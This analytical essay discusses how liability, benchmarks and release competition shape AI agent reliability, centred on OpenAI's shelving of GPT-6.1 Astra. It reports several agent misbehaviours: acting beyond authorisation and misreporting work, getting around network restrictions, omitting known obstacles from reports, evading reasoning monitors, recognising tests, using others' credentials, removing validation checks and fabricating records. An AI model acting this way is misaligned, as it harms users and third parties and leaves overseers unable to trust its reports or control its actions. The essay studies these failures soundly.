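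The invoice example assumes that the company bears all losses, but a misdirected payment also harms the supplier waiting for the money. Suppose the company bears only 1 of the 30 units and outsiders bear the other 29. The bold agent is then worth 0.90 per invoice to the company and the cautious one 0.86, so the company chooses the bold agent. When everyone's losses count, the values are still −0.55 and 0.28.

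Legal liability can correct this choice by making the company bear some of the harm. In a 2024 case cited by Princeton University, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's output. In the example of the bold and cautious agents, the company prefers the cautious one once it bears more than 2.33 of the 30 units of harm, or about 8%. If only the bold agent were available, the company would keep using it until the company bore more than 19 units. Modest liability may therefore lead companies to choose the safer of two products without stopping them from using a harmful one when it is the only one available.

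Users and deploying businesses can also disagree about what counts as a failure. The Princeton submission describes an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of approval, a customer who tries three times has a 94% chance of getting the refund at least once. That customer may find the agent helpful, but the airline has lost control of its refund policy, and customers who ask only once are less likely to get a refund. Something like pass@3 measures how well the agent serves the persistent customer, while the airline needs every attempt to follow its policy.

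Third parties have the weakest position because they neither rate nor choose the agent. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system's database. The patients were not OpenAI's customers in that episode, so no product metric would have recorded their objections. Unlike user satisfaction and average benchmark scores, a minimum standard can protect such people if it explicitly limits harm to them.

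### Scores, sales and release dates

A buyer can compare benchmark scores and prices before signing a contract, but usually learns about unnoticed failures much later, if at all. This gives developers a reason to compete on scores and prices. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) describes an example from November 2026. OpenAI said Astra scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also noted that the Fable score excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

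A price difference that large matters to customers, but a small difference in reliability can cancel it. Suppose one agent costs \$2 per task and another costs \$0.10. The cheaper agent saves \$190 over 100 tasks. One additional unnoticed failure costing \$190 cancels that saving, and a table of scores and prices would not show it.

OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts its section on safety and alignment after five sections on everyday work, professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, an order that reflects what OpenAI expects buyers to look for. But commercial pressure can also favor reliability. OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and told customers they could delegate to it with greater confidence. A business that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to value that claim, provided someone can verify it.

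Public rankings of reliability could make such claims easier to verify. Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 indicators, and the company says it funds the public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. It also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since an Nvidia model came last in the test of hidden instructions, where attacks on it succeeded 94.3% of the time. But once a reliability ranking affects sales, developers will have a reason to train for it, so the ranking will need the same protection against leaks and tuning as any other benchmark.

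In a release race, a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both would prefer to test for longer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) places the GPT-6.2 launch days before Anthropic's stock market debut and during an OpenAI funding round at a valuation of \$1.25 trillion. The timing shows that the commercial stakes were high, but not that competition determined the release date. OpenAI had accepted a delay two months earlier under much the same pressure.

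### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness" (stopping before a job is complete), but worse at staying within users' limits. It could continue without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and Rai reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

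Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with users. Jain also said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off and, according to Digital Trends, that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles.

Persistence can backfire in the invoice example. Suppose the cautious agent used to hand back 10 of every 100 invoices, and training makes it attempt 7 of those. It completes 6 and fails unnoticed on 1. Its success rate rises from 88% to 94%, which a benchmark of completed tasks would report as a clear improvement. But its expected value per invoice falls from 0.28 to 0.04, because the additional hidden failure subtracts 30 and the six successes add only 6.

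Press reports of the decision give neither benchmark scores for GPT-6.1 Astra nor rates for the behaviours that held it back, so the trade-off is unknown. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI said a different model was involved in an incident a week before the decision, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

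The gains on complex tasks probably also appeared in the benchmark scores, and if so, a policy of putting benchmarks first would have favoured release. OpenAI evidently didn't follow that policy, and it didn't let users decide by releasing the model and collecting their reactions. Many users might have welcomed an agent that gave up less often, at least until it did something they hadn't authorised. OpenAI's decision fits MiniMax's position if "the user" means the user's interests, but then the developer must judge what those interests are.

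Jain's mention of a bar best fits a minimum standard. The remark about a trade-off is consistent with this, because a developer still has to decide how high to set the bar. OpenAI has no published pass mark that outsiders can check, whereas aviation certification does. The episode also counts against the simplest version of the view that greater capability will resolve the conflict, since the newer model was better at hard tasks but worse at respecting limits than its predecessor.

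OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, along with a cheaper model called GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate entry called "Blocker Deception", apparently for this problem.

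OpenAI released this model with a known reliability fault that resembles one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder this time, and OpenAI may also have considered the reporting problem tolerable once the agent stayed within its permissions. Without comparable failure rates for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, it isn't possible to tell whether the model improved enough to meet the same standard or OpenAI accepted a lower one.

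Leaving obstacles out of an agent's report matters most when people use that report to decide what to check. If such omissions reduced the share of failures the invoice clerk catches from 95% to 80%, the bold agent's value would fall from 0.78 to 0.55. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released both models at the same time in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex, and the interface that other companies use to build products. A single release decision therefore covered programmers who read every change and businesses that may run the model without review. Under the Princeton proposal, those businesses would need to apply their own, stricter threshold.

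OpenAI also relied on safeguards outside the model. It expanded monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. External controls can make a less reliable model acceptable, as the clerk does in the example. But according to the same documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning, which weakens one of those controls.

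thezvi argues that similar alignment scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and the challenges grow with each generation. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI's finding that some test-aware models respected warnings more often in production shows that the error can run in the other direction. OpenAI says it bases release decisions on much more than fixed tests, including observations from internal use and searches by auditor agents that keep altering a task until the model misbehaves. Those searches have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such discoveries can justify holding a model back, but they don't give a failure rate that a customer could compare with the cost of a mistake.
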